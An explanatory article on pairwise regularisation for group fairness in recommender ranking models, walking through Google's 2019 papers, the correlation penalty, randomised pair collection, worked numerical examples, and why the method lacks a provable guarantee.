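# Pairwise regularisation for fair ranking: why it lacks provable guarantees and why production systems use it

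## Ranking models, group fairness and what a guarantee would have to cover

Pairwise regularisation is a way of training the ranking models in recommender systems, which pick the videos, products or posts a person sees. It adds a training penalty that grows when the model is better at identifying what users want among items from one group than among items from another. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2019 and tested it on one of the company's production systems. In the same paper, they wrote that it does not provably achieve the fairness it aims for.

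### How a recommender ranks items

A large service cannot run a complex model on every item each time a user opens the page, so it works in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for developers, lists three: candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. Candidate generation, which researchers more often call retrieval, has to be fast, and on YouTube it cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A second model, called the ranking model or ranker, then scores these candidates, and about ten reach the screen. Re-ranking adjusts the order by removing items the user has disliked and moving fresher ones up, and it can also be used to promote diversity or fairness.

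The ranker typically scores each candidate separately. It uses information about the user and the moment (such as watch history, language, country and time) and the item's features to predict, for instance, the probability that this user will watch this video. The system then sorts the candidates by their scores. Google's page *Scoring* gives two reasons for not using retrieval to rank the candidates as well. Many services run several candidate generators whose scores may not be comparable, and a small pool of candidates allows a more complex model with more features.

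Generative models have changed the components of this pipeline more than its overall structure. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys recommenders in which a language model generates the identifier of a user's next item, token by token. Such a model usually serves as one retrieval channel, passing between a hundred and more than a thousand candidates to a downstream ranker. The exception is end-to-end generation, which the video platform Kuaishou pioneered with OneRec, a system that can show the model's first few outputs directly to the user. But OneRec worked better as a candidate generator. In an online test, showing its own top results raised the time people spent in the app by 0.01% over the older pipeline, while having a separate reward model choose among its candidates raised it by 0.54%. Most systems therefore still have a ranker to which a fairness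 method can be applied.

### Group fairness and equality of opportunity

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as group fair to the extent that it produces similar outcomes for different groups. In a recommender, the groups may be the people who receive the recommendations or the people who supply the items. Pairwise regularisation deals mainly with groups of items. If a social network ranked one demographic group's posts too low, fewer people would see them, and the group would have less of a voice on the service.

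"Similar outcomes" can mean several incompatible things. Demographic parity, an early definition, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group, regardless of individual differences. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy this rule by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. They also objected that where the groups default at different rates, the rule would forbid even a perfect predictor of default.

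Their alternative compares only those people who merit the favourable decision. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan, Ŷ = 1 for a decision to lend, and A for the applicant's group, which is 0 or 1. Equality of opportunity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The criterion requires reliable applicants in group 0 and group 1 to have the same chance of getting the loan. Suppose a bank lends to 90 of every 100 reliable applicants in one group and to 70 of every 100 in the other. The bank fails the criterion because its true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, and this difference is a fairness gap. A perfect predictor always meets the criterion, since it approves every reliable applicant in both groups.

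### Training loss and regulariser

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers so as to make a quantity called the training loss small. The loss compares the model's predictions with recorded outcomes; a common choice is squared error, (prediction − outcome)², summed over all the examples. A regulariser is a second term in the same sum, and it measures something else that the engineers would like to have less of. Training then minimises

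training loss + λ × penalty,

where λ, the penalty weight, is a number that the engineers fix beforehand. Nothing in this sum forbids an unfair model. The penalty only makes unfairness costly, and training will put up with some of it wherever the gain in accuracy is worth more.

The penalty also cannot be the fairness gap itself. Training takes small steps that lower the sum, so each term should respond smoothly to small changes in the model. A true positive rate counts decisions, so it stays flat until a decision flips and then jumps. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the rate they care about. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, describe surrogates as the dominant approach to fair classification because they scale to large datasets, while exact optimisation of the rates does not.

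### The two papers of 2019

The method comes from two papers that are easy to confuse because they share the same first four authors. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), here called the classifier paper, dates from January 2019 and appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society. It studies a Google model that decides whether an example breaks a product policy. If the model's score passes a threshold, the service takes action against the example, which harms the user behind it. Because a positive prediction is the harmful one, the researchers adapted equality of opportunity to require equal false positive rates, meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same share of policy-abiding examples in each group. To push the model towards this, they introduced the correlation penalty, which is the absolute correlation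 between the model's outputs and group membership among the policy-abiding examples.

Two months later, Beutel, Chen and colleagues presented *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) at KDD, a large data-mining conference. A ranker puts items in order without a threshold or yes-or-no decisions, so there are no false positives to count. An item with a predicted click probability of only 0.6 still goes to the top of the page if every other candidate scores lower. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of candidates for the same request, one that the user clicked and one that the user did not. Pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs in which the model scores the clicked item higher. A ranker is fair in this sense when its pairwise accuracy is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to, holding constant how much the user engaged with the item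 after the click. The pairwise regulariser is the correlation penalty computed over these pairs.

Both papers acknowledge the lack of a proof. The classifier paper describes the penalty as "not provably optimal at convergence", meaning there is no proof that training settles on the best model. It also says that minimising the penalty "does not provably minimize the fairness metric", which is more serious because training could work perfectly and still not minimise the metric. The recommender paper says that the approach, when applied to ranking, "does not provably achieve pairwise fairness", but justifies using it by its "strong empirical performance and ease of use, crucial for production applications". Neither paper identifies the step at which a proof would fail.

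### What a proof covers and what a measurement covers

To see what the two papers do without, it helps to have a real guarantee in view. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed building learning algorithms that satisfy conditions of the form

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it produces from D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, with values of zero or below considered tolerable, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For fairness, one can set g to the fairness gap minus a tolerance ε. The condition then requires the algorithm to return a model whose gap is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated this approach by predicting the grades of 43,303 university students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted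 grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two variants of their algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

Such an algorithm must be able to return no solution. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), which applies the same idea to fairness, notes that with very little data and very strict settings, it may be impossible for any useful algorithm to provide the promised confidence. In that case, its method returns no solution. Training with a penalty, by contrast, always returns a model, however large the remaining gap.

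The inequality is also a statement about the algorithm, and it holds before any model is trained. It does not cover models trained by a third party. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that an algorithm of this kind can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by someone else.

Unlike a guarantee, a measurement describes how one finished model behaved on particular data. The recommender paper measured its model with live users. For a small share of requests, the system showed two randomly chosen candidates in random order and recorded which one the user clicked. The results are valuable because they come from a system people were really using, but they hold only for that model in that period. The researchers reported on one test model, picked at random from a set, and because the ranker trains continuously on new interactions, any model that replaced it had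 to be measured again.

Industry relies mostly on measurement. Yan and colleagues interviewed eleven practitioners at seven big technology companies in 2022, and one described the job as a loop of validating, testing online and improving. In a typical project, the practitioners wrote more than five new fairness metrics to suit the system. The sample is small, but all of them worked for companies that each serve over a billion customers a year.

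A method with a proof is not always better, because the proof holds only under its assumptions, and those may leave out what goes wrong in practice. Hardt and colleagues prove that a simple adjustment to a finished model's outputs gives the best predictor obtainable from those outputs that satisfies their criterion. They assume that the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups is known, and explicitly set aside the errors from estimating it on a finite sample. That is reasonable for two large groups but less so for a tiny one.

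### The four links of a guarantee

An inequality like the one from Thomas and colleagues, with g defined as the ranker's true gap in pairwise accuracy, would give the ranker a guarantee directly. A penalty reduces a number during training, and four statements must all be true for that reduction to guarantee anything about the rankings users see. Each statement needs its own test, in the order below.

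1. A penalty of zero implies equal accuracy. The penalty is a surrogate, and a surrogate can vanish while the quantity behind it does not. For classifiers, Song and colleagues show that minimising a fairness surrogate leads to the intended decisions only under certain conditions, which involve the accuracy loss and the fairness loss jointly: two losses that are sound separately may not be sound in combination. Their theorem concerns penalties that add up example by example. A correlation does not, so it would need a proof of its own.

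2. Training reaches a stated level. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, take as their standard strict compliance with a level of fairness fixed in advance. Methods that act during training have so far missed it, they argue, because they rely on surrogates or on soft penalties. A soft penalty names no level at all. The engineers choose λ, train, and find out afterwards how large a gap λ has bought them.

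3. The level holds on new data. Training sees a sample, and a model can close the gap on that sample without closing it for the users who arrive next week. Exact equality is too much to ask here. Song and colleagues note that no method can guarantee it on finite data, which is why serious guarantees come with a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ.

4. A fair ranker makes a fair recommender. The ranker can only order what retrieval passes on, and *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) describes this dependence as inherent in multi-stage designs. Suppose retrieval drops most of one group's items. The ranker may treat the few that survive with perfect evenness, its pairwise accuracy may be identical for both groups, and users will still hardly ever see the group. The recommender paper assumes this problem away, and openly: its measures presuppose that the retrieval system is "in some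 sense" fair, and the researchers add that what fairness would mean for retrieval is itself a matter for further work.

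## How the pairwise regulariser is built

The pairwise regulariser has nearly the same formula as the classifier penalty it extends. Most of the new work was in collecting pairs that show what users prefer and defining what it means to rank those pairs fairly.

### The correlation penalty for a classifier

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted classifiers to satisfy the 80% rule, a guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, the share of one group that receives a favourable decision should be at least 80% of the share in the other group. As a smooth surrogate for this ratio, they used the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which separates acceptances from rejections. The covariance is positive when members of the group tend to lie further towards the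 accepting side than everyone else.

In the classifier paper, Beutel and colleagues replaced the distance with the model's score and divided the covariance by the spread of the scores and of the group labels, which turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1. They computed this correlation only over negative examples, meaning those that human raters judged to be within the product policy. Over all examples, the penalty would pull the groups' average scores together even if one group broke the policy more often, much as demographic parity does.

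The training objective is the ordinary loss plus λ|Corr|, where

Corr = [(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μ_f)(sᵢ − μ_s)] / (σ_f σ_s).

Here n is the number of negative examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's score for example i, and sᵢ is 1 if example i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The symbols μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores and group labels.

This is the standard formula. Beutel and colleagues printed a different one, which sums the two factors separately, and the conference version has the same misprint. Read literally, with the mean subtracted inside each sum, the printed formula gives zero for every model, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The correct formula multiplies the two deviations for each example and then sums the products, as in the covariance of Zafar and colleagues.

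Since group membership takes only two values, the formula simplifies to

Corr = (m₁ − m₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / σ_f,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the negative examples in group 1 and group 0, and p is the share of negative examples that come from group 1. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the two averages match. In the documentation of TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, Google claims more: that the result is zero only if the two distributions of scores are indistinguishable. That is wrong, since two groups can have the same average score and very different shares of scores above the threshold. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, a follow-up from Google, acknowledge that a correlation of zero does not guarantee independence.

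Training computes the penalty on a minibatch, a small random sample drawn at each step. If a minibatch contains nobody from one of the groups, σ_s is zero and the correlation is undefined. Small groups therefore need to be sampled deliberately, especially with pairs.

### Collecting pairs in random order

A ranker's ordinary logs are a poor guide to preferences. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) gives the usual model of the problem:

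P(click) = P(relevant | item, user) × P(examination | position).

The second factor is position bias. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so an item can collect clicks because of its position. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, observed this in a search engine for academic articles. Users clicked the fifth result on only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the researchers moved it to first or second place.

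Beutel and colleagues remove this bias with a randomised experiment. On a small share of queries, the system shows two randomly chosen candidates in positions two and three, in random order. If the user clicks one of them, the system records the query, the pair, the clicked item and how much the user engaged with that item afterwards. Most of these queries yield no pair because the user clicks neither item.

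Suppose users examine position two 60% of the time and position three 40% of the time, and that item X is relevant to 10% of users and item Y to 8%. If the system always put Y in position two and X in position three, Y would get clicks on 4.8% of queries and X on 4.0%, so users would wrongly appear to prefer Y. If the order is random, users examine each item 50% of the time on average. X then gets clicks on 5.0% of queries and Y on 4.0%, in proportion to their relevance.

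Choosing the two items at random removes another distortion. A normal log contains only items that the previous ranker placed high enough to be seen, so a group that the ranker wrongly placed low would hardly appear in the data used to detect the problem. In the experiment, every retrieved candidate has an equal chance of being shown.

A similar design, FairPairs, swaps neighbouring search results with a probability of 50% and counts clicks on the lower result of each pair. Radlinski and Joachims had proved that the more relevant document gets more clicks from the lower position if two assumptions hold. A click must depend on the relevance of the documents shown and not on their identity, and a document's own relevance must affect its chance of a click more than the relevance of the document above it does. They tested the design over about three months and 44,399 queries by inserting the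 fiftieth result among the top eight. As expected, users clicked it less often than the better-ranked results it was paired with, and the difference was statistically significant for the top five.

The proof does not apply directly to Google's experiment, which counts clicks on either item and draws from the whole candidate set instead of swapping neighbouring items. But it shows the kind of assumption an "unbiased" preference depends on. Randomisation cannot correct for a misleadingly attractive thumbnail or title, which stays with the item in either position, or for users who skip items they already know. Both items come from the retrieved candidates, so the data exclude anything that retrieval dropped.

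### Pairwise accuracy and its two parts

The ranker in the recommender paper predicts whether the user will click each candidate and how much the user will engage afterwards, for example by watching longer or making a purchase. A fixed function g combines these predictions into one score, and pairwise accuracy depends on how often this score is higher for the clicked item.

Beutel and colleagues compute pairwise accuracy separately for pairs whose clicked item belongs to group 0 and pairs whose clicked item belongs to group 1. Comparing the two accuracies directly would treat every click as equally valuable, and a system tuned to equalise them could promote clickbait. Their definition of pairwise fairness therefore holds engagement after the click constant, which in practice means sorting it into four levels. They condition on observed engagement and do not test the model's prediction of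 it, because nobody can know how a user would have engaged with the item they did not click.

*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes this as the first pairwise fairness metric for ranking predictions, but objects that the researchers don't say whether an item's merit is part of its click probability. The objection is sound, because if users pass over one group's items out of prejudice, the experiment records their choices as preferences even when the order is randomised.

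Pairwise accuracy can also be equal across groups even when a ranking favours one of them. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with six items, three from group A and three from group B. In the first case, the user clicks A1 and the system has ranked the items A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3. In the second, the user clicks B1 and the ranking is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. The clicked item ranks ahead of two of the five others both times, so pairwise accuracy is 2/5 for both groups. But in the second case, every item from group B ranks below every item from group A.

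Splitting the comparisons by the group of the unclicked item brings out the difference:

| Clicked item | All comparisons | Against its own group | Against the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2/5 | 0/2 | 2/3 |
| B1 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0/3 |

Intra-group accuracy covers pairs whose items come from the same group, and inter-group accuracy covers pairs whose items come from different groups. Intra-group fairness requires the system to be as good at finding the wanted item among group A's items as among group B's. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that this amounts to each group having the same ROC AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality. Inter-group fairness requires a clicked A item to rank above an unclicked B item as often as a clicked B item ranks above an unclicked A item. In the example, these rates are 2/3 and 0.

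Overall accuracy is an average of the two parts, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. For A1, it is 2/5 × 0 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5, and for B1, it is 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 0 = 2/5. The weights matter a lot when one group is small. If a group supplies one candidate in a hundred, its clicked items are compared almost entirely with items from the other group, while the other group's clicked items are compared almost entirely with items from their own group. Equal inter-group accuracy would then not make overall accuracy equal, because the two groups' overall figures would mostly reflect different kinds of pairs.

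*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) extends the scheme to any number of groups. With K groups, the accuracies form a K × K table. The cell in row i and column j is the accuracy on pairs with a clicked item from group i and an unclicked item from group j, so the diagonal holds the intra-group accuracies and the other cells hold the inter-group ones. The table grows from four cells with two groups to a hundred with ten, and estimating each cell requires enough recorded clicks.

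### What equal accuracy implies about position

Pairwise accuracy has a direct link to an item's place in the list. An item's position equals the number of candidates minus the number of candidates it outscores. With n candidates, its expected position is therefore

n − (n − 1) × pairwise accuracy.

In the six-item example, this gives 6 − 5 × 2/5 = 4, and both A1 and B1 are fourth. More generally, Theorem 1 of the recommender paper shows that if a recommender achieves pairwise fairness, clicked items with a given level of engagement have the same expected position in both groups. The proof substitutes one group's accuracy for the other's in the formula for position. Beutel and colleagues write n where the exact expression has n − 1, which would place a perfectly ranked item at position zero, but the error affects both groups equally, so the conclusion still holds.

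The theorem depends on the number of candidates, which the paper's set-up fixes for every query. Suppose instead that people who click group 0's items tend to get lists of 100 candidates, and people who click group 1's items tend to get lists of 500. With a pairwise accuracy of 0.8 for both groups, the expected positions of the clicked items would be about 21 and 101.

Even with lists of equal length, average position is a poor guide to what users see. If half of group 0's wanted items rank first and the other half rank twenty-first, while all of group 1's wanted items rank eleventh, both groups have an average position of eleven and the same pairwise accuracy. On a screen that shows ten items, users see half of what they wanted from group 0 and nothing of what they wanted from group 1. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) puts a range of such metrics into a common notation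 and identifies pairwise fairness as the exception, because most of the others weight each position by the attention it receives. In a pairwise metric, a swap between positions 1 and 2 counts as much as a swap between positions 301 and 302.

The advantage of ignoring attention is that the metric needs click data and group labels only for the sampled pairs, whereas exposure metrics in their original form need them for the complete ranking. Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items.

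### The penalty on pairs

The recommender paper trains the ranker to minimise

training loss + |Corr(A, B)|,

where the correlation runs over the pairs from the randomised experiment. For a pair of items j and j′, with y equal to 1 for a clicked item and 0 for an unclicked one, and s equal to the item's group,

A = (score of j − score of j′) × (y − y′)

B = (s − s′) × (y − y′).

The factor y − y′ is +1 if j is the clicked item and −1 if j′ is, so the order of the pair makes no difference. Prost and colleagues give the same quantities more simply. A, the margin, is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's, and B is the clicked item's group minus the unclicked item's. A is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly and negative when it does not. B is +1 when the user chose a group 1 item over a group 0 item, −1 when the user chose a group 0 item over a group 1 item, and 0 when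 both items come from the same group.

If the correlation is negative, the model tends to have larger margins when the clicked item comes from group 0, so it separates wanted from unwanted items more clearly for that group. The penalty uses the absolute value of the correlation, so an advantage for either group increases the penalty. The printed objective has no penalty weight in front of the correlation, although the classifier paper includes one.

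The regulariser doesn't require a ranker built to compare items. It works with a model that scores candidates one at a time and keeps its ordinary loss, computed on the ordinary logs. The penalty uses the difference between two of the model's scores during training, and the served model needs no group labels. The function g that combines the predictions must be known and differentiable, so that training can compute how the correlation changes with the model's parameters.

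Because the pairs are scarce and one group may be small, Beutel and colleagues rebalance them so that each group supplies the clicked item in about half of them. They say they do this to have enough data for a meaningful calculation. The rebalancing also strengthens the penalty. The simplified formula for the correlation applies to inter-group pairs too, with average margins in place of average scores, and its factor √(p(1 − p)) is largest when p, here the share of pairs whose clicked item is from group 1, is one half. If that share were only 1%, the same difference in average margins, with the same spread, would produce a correlation about a fifth as large.

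A single correlation also pools pairs from all levels of engagement, but pairwise fairness requires equality at each level. An advantage for group 0 at low engagement could cancel out an advantage for group 1 at high engagement. Where this is a concern, Beutel and colleagues suggest sorting the pairs into buckets by engagement.

### A computation on four pairs

Take four inter-group pairs with invented scores:

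| Pair | Clicked item | Unclicked item | A (margin) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | group 0, score 0.75 | group 1, score 0.30 | 0.45 | −1 |
| 2 | group 0, score 0.45 | group 1, score 0.40 | 0.05 | −1 |
| 3 | group 1, score 0.55 | group 0, score 0.40 | 0.15 | +1 |
| 4 | group 1, score 0.35 | group 0, score 0.60 | −0.25 | +1 |

The model correctly ranks both pairs in which the clicked item is from group 0, but only one of the two in which the clicked item is from group 1, so inter-group accuracy is 100% for group 0 and 50% for group 1.

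The average margin is 0.10, so the margins deviate from it by 0.35, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.35. The average of their squares is 0.0625, which makes the standard deviation of A 0.25. B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each deviation of A by the corresponding value of B gives −0.35, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.35, which average −0.15. The correlation is −0.15 / (0.25 × 1) = −0.6, and the penalty is 0.6.

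Training shrinks the penalty by lowering the margins of pairs 1 and 2, where the clicked item is in group 0 and the unclicked item is in group 1, and raising the margins of pairs 3 and 4, where the groups are reversed. Both changes push every group 1 score up and every group 0 score down, regardless of what the user clicked. Only the ordinary training loss still rewards the model for distinguishing wanted items from unwanted ones.

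The regulariser pushes some pairs harder than others. Raising the margin of pair 3 by 0.01 lowers the penalty by about 0.011, but the same change to pair 4 lowers it by less than 0.002. Pair 4, the only pair the model gets wrong, therefore receives about a seventh of the push that pair 3 does. This happens because the correlation is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation of the margins. Raising pair 4's margin brings the two groups' averages closer together, but it also makes the margins less spread out, which by itself increases the correlation.

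The push can reverse. If pairs 2 and 3 swapped margins, the penalty would be 0.8, and training could reduce it by making pair 4 worse. The reversal affects only pairs whose margins are more than 1/|Corr| standard deviations from the average. At a correlation of 0.1, that is ten standard deviations, so it should be rare unless the correlation is strong.

Suppose the model responds to the original penalty in the simplest way, by adding 0.15 to every group 1 score. The margins become 0.30, −0.10, 0.30 and −0.10. Both groups now average 0.10, and the correlation is zero. Inter-group accuracy is 50% for both groups, so the gap has closed, but only because group 0 has lost accuracy. Pair 2, which used to be right, is now wrong. Group 1 has gained no accuracy, since pair 4 is still wrong.

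In real training, the ordinary loss would penalise a uniform shift that made the predicted click rates for group 1 too high. That penalty does not ensure fairness, since Beutel and colleagues prove that a model can predict each group's average click rate accurately and still fail the pairwise criterion.

### Pairs from the same group

When both items in a pair belong to the same group, s − s′ is zero and so is B, whichever item the user clicked. If a set contains only intra-group pairs, the standard deviation of B and the covariance in the numerator are therefore both zero, and the correlation is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids the error, but the penalty is then zero for every model and has no effect on training.

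Mixing in inter-group pairs makes the correlation defined again, but it still does not measure intra-group gaps. A pair of group 0 items and a pair of group 1 items both have B = 0, so the formula cannot distinguish them. If the model orders group 0's items almost perfectly among themselves and group 1's almost at random, swapping the group labels on all the intra-group pairs makes group 1 the well-ordered group but leaves the correlation unchanged. The intra-group margins still affect the average and spread of A, but their effect does not depend on which group they came from.

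The recommender paper's wording obscures this limit. Beutel and colleagues write that someone concerned with "intra-group pairwise fairness" can restrict the data to pairs where s ≠ s′. Those pairs are inter-group, so "intra-group" must be a slip for "inter-group". Their experiment supports this reading, because they apply the penalty to inter-group pairs to improve inter-group fairness.

They also describe B in prose as the clicked item's group membership, which does not quite match their formula. On inter-group pairs, both versions give the same correlation, because the clicked item's group determines the other item's group. On intra-group pairs, the prose version would work, because B would be 0 for pairs from group 0 and 1 for pairs from group 1, and the correlation would compare the groups' average margins. A team that wanted to reduce an intra-group gap could therefore use the clicked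 item's group as B and keep only pairs where s = s′.

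## What the penalties did in Google's systems

Google's researchers tested the correlation penalty on a classifier that enforces a product policy, and the pairwise regulariser on a large recommender. In both systems, the targeted fairness gap almost closed. But the published results are mostly ratios between groups, and most of the classifier's improvement came from a larger model, before the team added any penalty.

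### The policy classifier

Human raters cannot review every example the classifier handles, so they score a small sample from 0 to 1, and the model learns to predict the average score.

Beutel and colleagues knew the group membership of only a small number of users, who had volunteered their demographic details. They could use these users' examples to train and test the model, but group membership could not be an input because most users had not shared it. They studied two groups, which they call Group 1 and Group 2. For each, they measured the false positive ratio, which is the group's false positive rate divided by the rate outside the group. A ratio of 2 means that the model wrongly flags policy-abiding examples from the group twice as often as those from outside it. They trained the model ten times for each setting and averaged the results.

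| Model | Ratio for Group 1 | Ratio for Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 1.04 | not reported |
| Neural network with a penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network with a penalty for each group | not reported | 1.11 |

The original model was linear, a weighted sum of features. Replacing it with a small neural network brought Group 1's ratio down from 2.62 to 1.44, and adding the correlation penalty brought it down to 1.05. About three quarters of the total fall therefore came from a model with no fairness term. The network also made fewer mistakes on Group 1's examples. Group 2's ratio fell too, but the false positive rate rose both inside and outside the group.

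Beutel and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting sets of starting figures and does not reconcile them. An early passage gives the original linear model's ratios as 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2, but the later account of the improvements starts from 2.62 and 1.76. The paper also gives two figures for Group 2 under the plain neural network, 1.25 in one paragraph and 1.37 in another.

A change of measure might explain the different starting points. Beutel and colleagues noticed that a larger share of Group 1's examples were close to the policy threshold, where raters disagree and a model is more likely to make mistakes. They therefore proposed comparing examples with similar average ratings. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of difficult examples and 1% of easy ones, whichever group they come from. If half of one group's examples are difficult but only a tenth of everyone else's are,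 the false positive rates are 5.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of 2.9. Comparing only examples of similar difficulty would bring the ratio down to 1. The higher figures may be raw and the lower ones adjusted in this way, but the paper refers to the same charts for both.

The adjustment depends on the raters being fair. If they tend to give one group's acceptable examples higher scores, those examples will look difficult, and the adjusted ratio will understate the model's mistakes on them. Beutel and colleagues assume the ratings are unbiased and say this is hard to check.

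They also report no figures for violations that the model missed after they added the penalty. A classifier can lower its false positive rate by flagging fewer items overall, so the ratios alone do not show whether the model still enforced the policy as well as before.

### Adversarial training and the move to a penalty

The team first tried adversarial training, which trains two parts of a model against each other. The main part makes the usual predictions. The second part, the adversary, predicts which group an example belongs to from the main part's last internal layer, which produces the final score. Training improves the adversary's predictions while also changing the main part to make them worse. If the adversary can do no better than chance, it has found no information about the group in that layer. Beutel and colleagues trained the adversary only on policy-abiding examples because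 they wanted to equalise false positive rates.

The adversarial method worked about as well as the penalty, with a ratio of 1.04 for Group 1 against 1.05, and it also lowered Group 1's false positive rate. But it was hard to train. Ordinary training reduces one fixed quantity, whereas here each part's target moves whenever the other part changes. Training can fail to settle, or the main part can remove signs of the group by discarding information it needs for its task. *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020), Google's announcement of its public software for these penalties, reports that adversarial training "too frequently caused models to degenerate". This slowed down the product teams that used it and made new teams wary. The correlation penalty avoids the problem because it has no second part to train.

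Neither Google account gives a figure for how often adversarial training failed or how much its results varied. Outside evidence supports the complaint, at least for classifiers. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments with various fairness methods on 14 datasets. They could generally control the trade-off between fairness and accuracy by changing the weight of the fairness term, but not with adversarial training, even in a version they had chosen for its stability. The experiments covered penalties other than Google's correlation penalty, so they do not show how stable that penalty is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, argue that existing penalties are also sensitive to small changes in a model's parameters, which makes the fairness they achieve less robust.

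### Fairness for a second group

When the team penalised only the correlation with Group 1, Group 2's ratio fell only slightly, from 1.37 to 1.31. Adding a separate penalty for Group 2 lowered its ratio to 1.11, still further from equality than the 1.05 that Group 1 had reached under the first penalty alone. Beutel and colleagues do not report Group 1's ratio with both penalties in place, so it is unclear whether the second penalty reversed some of Group 1's improvement.

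Group 2's ratio fell without a drop in its own false positive rate, so the improvement must have come from more mistakes on everyone else's examples. The researchers call this unfortunate and say that making the model more accurate for the group is important future work.

### The recommender

The recommender experiment concerned a subgroup that makes up about 0.2% of all items. Beutel and colleagues do not say what the items are or what defines the subgroup. They compared the production ranker, a neural network, with a version that had the same architecture plus the pairwise regulariser, applied to inter-group pairs. They computed the penalty on a random half of the pairs from the randomised experiment and measured the result on the other half, so the model could not score well just by fitting its training pairs.

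For each kind of comparison, they averaged pairwise accuracy over the four levels of engagement and divided the average for other items by the average for the subgroup. An advantage of 8.3% for other items means this ratio was 1.083.

| Pairwise accuracy | Advantage of other items before | Advantage of other items after |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-group pairs | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Intra-group pairs | 14.9% | 16.7% |
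| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The inter-group advantage, which the penalty targeted, almost vanished, partly because accuracy fell for other items. The intra-group advantage grew slightly. The regulariser cannot detect intra-group gaps, so there was no reason to expect an improvement. Beutel and colleagues treat the rise as little change, and without error bars there is no way to tell whether it was more than noise.

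The researchers left the intra-group gap alone because items outside the subgroup are more varied, so two of them are usually easier to tell apart than two subgroup items. When they removed pairs of very similar subgroup items from the comparison, they found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the groups. This suggests that much of the 14.9% gap reflected how difficult the comparisons were.

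The original overall advantage, 8.3%, was smaller than both of its parts because the subgroup was small. The overall figure therefore mostly compares how well items outside the subgroup did against each other with how well subgroup items did against items outside it.

This allows the published figures to be checked against one another. If subgroup items are as rare among the candidates as among all items, dividing 1.356 by 1.083 shows that the production ranker did about 25% better when a wanted outside item faced a subgroup item than when it faced another outside item. The ranker was gaining accuracy by placing subgroup items low, which is correct whenever the user wants something else. After the penalty, the same calculation gives 1.026 divided by 1.025, or almost exactly 1, so the extra accuracy had gone. Beutel and colleagues describe the same pattern in their charts.

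Over all pairs, the production ranker placed subgroup items too low when users engaged little after the click and slightly too high when they engaged a lot. These errors partly cancel in the 8.3% average, even though the paper's definition of pairwise fairness requires equality at every level of engagement. There was no such cancellation in the inter-group gap, because items outside the subgroup had the advantage at all four levels.

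In most of the live experiments with the regulariser, overall user engagement was neutral compared with the production system. Beutel and colleagues do not report what happened in the rest. They find the result reassuring because the subgroup is so small, but its size also makes the test less sensitive, since a change that mainly affects 0.2% of items could be bad for the people who see those items and barely change total engagement. The neutral result does suggest that the penalty did not badly damage the ranking of other items.

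### Ratios without rates

Both papers leave out absolute values, which the researchers considered too sensitive to publish, so the charts of error rates and accuracies have no numbers on their vertical axes. A false positive ratio of 2.62 could mean rates of 2.62% and 1%, or 26.2% and 10%, which would be very different problems for the people affected.

The recommender's ratios are a little more informative because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. An advantage of 35.6% for other items means the subgroup's inter-group accuracy was at most about 74%. It could have been 70% against 95%, or 50% against 68%. In the second case, a ranker choosing at random between each clicked subgroup item and its rival would have done as well. The final advantage of 2.6% could equally have come from a good ranker or a poor one.

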